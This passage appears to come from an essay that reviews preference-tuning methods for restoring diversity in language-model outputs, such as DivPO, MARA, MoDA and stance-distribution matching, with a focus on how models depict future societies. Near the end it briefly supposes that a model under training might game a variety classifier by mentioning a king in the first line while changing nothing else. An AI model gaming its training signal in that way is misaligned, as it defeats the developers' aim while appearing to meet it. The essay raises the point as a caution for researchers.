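4. The method selects the rarest good answer as the preferred one and the most common poor answer as the rejected one. Rarity can mean a low probability under the model, unusual words, or the opinion of another language model.
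5. DPO trains the model on this pair.

Suppose a reward model scores descriptions of 2075 from 0 to 10. Three nearly identical accounts of the solar-powered flat score 9, 9 and 10, and an account of the street that owns its machines in common scores 7.5. Ordinary DPO would select the account that scored 10 as the preferred response. DivPO would select the account of the street, because it is rare and scores above the threshold of 7. If the reward model had given that account 6.5, perhaps because it read like a manifesto, DivPO would not have selected it.

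In one experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues asked for random characters, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. They measured variety as the number of different values divided by the number of valid answers. Llama 3.1 8B initially scored 24%. Training it with a version of DPO that uses the model's latest answers lowered the score to 9%, while the equivalent version of DivPO raised it to 54%. The reward model gave the two trained versions almost equal quality scores.

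The gain for stories is smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract's 74.6% increase in story diversity, which came with a 6.4% drop in quality compared with DPO, is for lists of five words that a story might use. An untrained copy of Llama then turned such lists into one-paragraph stories. At the same setting of ρ, those stories contained 15% more different words than the stories from DPO's lists, and their quality score was 2.3% lower. Raising ρ to 50% increased the gain to 30% and the quality loss to 6.7%. Stories with more different words do not necessarily have more varied plots, let alone depict more varied societies. None of the experiments tested safety.

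### Giving variety its own weight

DivPO keeps the objective of ordinary preference tuning. Soft Preference Learning, which Slocum and colleagues developed, changes it. The new objective gives separate weights to the two parts of the KL penalty, one for variety and one for staying close to the reference model:

E[r(y)] + α × H(π) − β × CE(π, π_ref)

H is the entropy of the model's answers, so a larger α rewards variety more. CE is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives answers that have low probability under the reference model. Ordinary RLHF is the special case where α equals β.

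When raters choose between two answers, the perfect solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p(y)^(1/α)

where p(y) is the share of raters who prefer that answer. In the earlier example with 55% of raters in favour of the flat, ordinary tuning at β = 0.05 would describe it 98% of the time. Raising α to 0.1 reduces this to 88%, and raising it to 1 gives 55%, the raters' own split.

The drawback of raising α is that it weakens the formula's reference term, which suppresses outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, including nonsense. If a garbled answer has one ten-thousandth of a good answer's probability under the reference model, the reference term alone would make it one hundredth as likely as the good answer at α = 0.1, and 63% as likely at α = 1. At α = 1, then, only the reward would keep it out.

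Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and found that the method works best when α is moderate. Quality begins to fall when α is high, which they think may be partly due to noise in the ratings. Up to that point, the method has an advantage over raising the sampling temperature because it adjusts the odds of whole answers instead of making every word choice more random. With α at twice β, the two example stories had different doctors and different relatives and were still readable, if a little odd. They also report that the method widened the range of views on society that the model expressed, which very few studies of these methods have tested.

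### Levelling the rewards of good answers

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues proposed, changes the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely. The developer chooses a threshold, τ. Answers that score below it keep their reward. Every answer y at or above it gets the new reward

r̄(y) = r(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

where z, the anchor, is the good answer with the highest probability under the reference model. The less likely a good answer was at the start, the larger the bonus it receives.

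Suppose the flat starts at 30% with a reward of 1.0, and the street starts at 2% with a reward of 0.9. Let τ be 0.8 and β be 0.05. Ordinary tuning would multiply the flat's starting odds of 15 to 1 by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, for final odds of about 111 to 1. Under MARA, the flat is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1.0, while the street's reward becomes 1 + 0.05 × ln 15, or about 1.135. The final odds are then 15 × exp(−0.135/0.05), or 1 to 1, so the model would give the two answers equally often.

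Real training achieved much less than that. In GX-Chen and colleagues' small chat assistant, the better of two MARA versions raised the number of distinct ideas in ten answers from 4.01 to 4.62. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so the increase could be due to chance. Variety of wording clearly rose, from 0.41 to 0.57, but variety of meaning as measured by embeddings fell from 0.220 to 0.193, as it did under ordinary training. The method does not seem to have reduced quality, since a second reward model, not used in training, scored this version higher than the ordinary ones. The experiment did not measure safety.

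Even perfect training would only make individual texts equally likely, so futures with more good descriptions would still appear more often. If there were nine good descriptions of an elected government for every one of common ownership, the model would show an elected government 90% of the time.

### A separate mode for variety

A company may not want varied answers to every request. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA (Mode-Conditioned Diversity Alignment), which trains one model to work in two modes. In the diverse mode, the model receives the same request six times, each time with an instruction such as "You are role 3". Without such an instruction, it answers normally.

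The six roles have no descriptions, so the model has to learn how they should differ. During training, a reward model scores the answer from each role. Any answer that scores above a threshold earns a bonus, which grows with the answer's distance from the most similar of the other five. The threshold is somewhat above the lowest score among five answers that the original model gave to the same request. Penalties discourage answers that are too long, switch language or mention the role's number. The threshold matters because when the researchers rewarded only variety, the answers varied even more, but accuracy in the diverse mode collapsed.

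When asked a hundred times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model answered *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contain "night", and the thriller *The Night Fire* is a much less convincing answer.

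The table compares Qwen3-8B before training with MoDA's diverse mode. Variety is the SBERT measure, and each test has its own scale for quality.

| Test | Variety, before → after | Quality, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests (NoveltyBench) | 0.22 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| The same, with written-out reasoning | 0.26 → 0.80 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| Scientific hypotheses | 0.14 → 0.55 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
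| The same, with written-out reasoning | 0.16 → 0.88 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
| Ideas for research papers | 0.16 → 0.18 | 4.25 → 3.96 |
| The same, with written-out reasoning | 0.14 → 0.19 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

Variety rose sharply in two of the three tests, but quality usually fell. The paper's main claim, that MoDA improves variety and quality together, combines results from the normal and diverse modes. On requests from Infinity-Chat, variety rose from 0.13 to 0.48 in the diverse mode. The quality figure, which rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, is the model's average accuracy on seven standard tests in the normal mode. It shows that training didn't damage the normal mode, which is valuable, but it doesn't measure the quality of the varied answers.

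The researchers acknowledge that more variety could mean more misleading or unsafe answers. One of their eleven tests measures truthfulness, but none measures whether the model still refuses dangerous requests in its diverse mode. That mode would need its own safety test before being used for fiction about 2100, because one role might learn to differ from the others by writing what they avoid.

### Bringing back what earlier training removed

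The MoDA paper also notes that the method can't produce more variety than the starting model is capable of. DivPO and Soft Preference Learning have a similar limit, because their experiments also began with finished assistants. In Olmo 3, most of the loss of variety in stories came during supervised fine-tuning, so a method that starts after that stage may find few unusual futures left to reward.

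*Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) takes answers from both the base model and the assistant. The assistant rewrites the base model's answers, and a filter removes any that are unsafe or don't follow the instructions. The method then builds DPO pairs that favour answers different from the rest. This is a sensible way to recover lost ideas while protecting safety, although the assistant might tone down a bleak or radical future when rewriting it.

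Other researchers start even earlier. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* proposes attaching descriptions of meaning to documents in the original training text and preserving the spread of those descriptions during later training. It also reports that supervised fine-tuning reduces variety more in larger models. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trains a base model further on creative writing, then uses reinforcement learning to reward variety. After the creative-writing training, the researchers also adjust the model's weights to recover its ability to follow instructions. They found that the size of this adjustment matters, because it has to preserve the variety gained from that training.

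### Choosing how often each perspective appears

Stance-distribution matching, from Dierking and colleagues, is designed for decisions that none of the methods above allows, such as having a tenth of the societies in a model's stories own their machines in common. The developer picks a dimension of values, such as individualism to collectivism, and sets a target for how often answers should fall at each point on that scale. During training, one language model judges which requests involve the dimension. The model in training answers each of those requests several times, and a second judge places every answer on the scale. The training objective includes a penalty that grows as the distribution of the combined answers moves away from the target.

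In the perfect solution, the share of each perspective is a compromise between what RLHF alone would produce and the target:

share(s) ∝ share_RLHF(s)^(1 − w) × target(s)^w

The weight w runs from 0, where the target has no effect, to 1, where the model matches it exactly. Suppose a model trained with RLHF alone would describe private ownership 98% of the time and common ownership 2%, and the target is 60% and 40%. At w = 0.5, common ownership appears 10% of the time, and at w = 0.9 it appears 32% of the time. The method doesn't change the odds between two answers that express the same perspective, so the best-written stories about common ownership are still the most likely ones on that subject. If the penalty for missing the target stays equally strong, training harder on the reward can't eliminate any perspective in the target, though it may make one very rare.

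The evidence so far is preliminary. Dierking and colleagues trained a Llama model in two settings, rewarding one side of one value dimension and setting a target for another. The rewarded side came to dominate, as intended, and the answers on the other dimension moved closer to their target. They did not test whether users could still steer the model away from its new default. They suggest combining this method with the recognition training that restored steerability in their earlier experiments, which might help users do so.

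The method controls the mix of answers across many requests, not across repetitions of one. A model could meet a target for forms of government by always describing a democracy when asked about schools and always a company town when asked about housing. People making different requests would collectively see both, but someone who repeated the same request might never see the alternative. The version Dierking and colleagues tested also requires a scale with two ends, which doesn't suit forms of government, although the theory would allow separate categories.

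Dierking and colleagues leave open how to choose the target. For depicted futures, the company that trains the model would set it by default, so its staff would decide how often monarchies, cooperatives and company towns appear in stories that millions of people read. Futures researchers could help draw up the list of societies, and a panel of the public could comment on the shares and on what to leave out. At the least, the company should publish the target. A minimum share for each kind of society would be easier to agree on than exact percentages, since people who disagree about how common monarchies should be in fiction may still agree that they shouldn't vanish. The target should apply only where the user has left the society open, as in stories and requests for alternatives, and not to forecasts.

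### More varied words, the same kind of story

Most of these methods are evaluated by counting words or comparing embeddings. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examines two features of stories that such measures can miss, the emotional arc (how feelings rise and fall over a story) and the type of opening. Both became less varied even when the researchers trained a model with techniques meant to preserve diversity. They tentatively suggest that the preference signal implicitly favours certain arcs and openings, and that training exploits and amplifies this. A method can therefore do well on surface measures while its stories still open the same way and follow the same emotional arc.

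The range of social arrangements could also stay narrow, because embeddings can easily miss a political order that two stories share. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) criticizes earlier work on diversity for not specifying which properties of a story are worth preserving.

Developers could correct this with existing methods. DivPO works with any measure of variety, and MoDA's developers say that other measures can replace their embedding distance. Either method could favor stories whose form of government appears nowhere else in the pool. A language model would have to classify the stories, because training involves too many for people to read. The model being trained might learn to mention a king in the first line and change nothing else, so people would need to check samples.

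Answers can also become more varied when the request doesn't call for it. Jain and colleagues found that every training method they compared, including one that directly rewards variety, made answers more varied even on tasks with a single correct answer. MoDA's normal mode and the relevance judge in stance-distribution matching are two ways to limit this.

Variety in wording is the easiest kind to restore, and DivPO and MARA both clearly do it. Verbalized Sampling has the best evidence of more varied ideas, because people who compared plots noticed the difference. MoDA's gains depend on embeddings, and MARA's gain in distinct ideas may be due to chance. Only Soft Preference Learning and stance-distribution matching have results on values, and those for stance-distribution matching are preliminary. Verbalized Sampling is the only one of these six methods whose developers report that it did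 not reduce safety.

Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on depicted futures. Verbalized Sampling would be the easiest to test first, because it needs no training. Researchers could collect 200 descriptions of 2075 with the prompt above and 200 with an ordinary request. Readers who don't know which request produced each description could then record who governs, owns and works in it.
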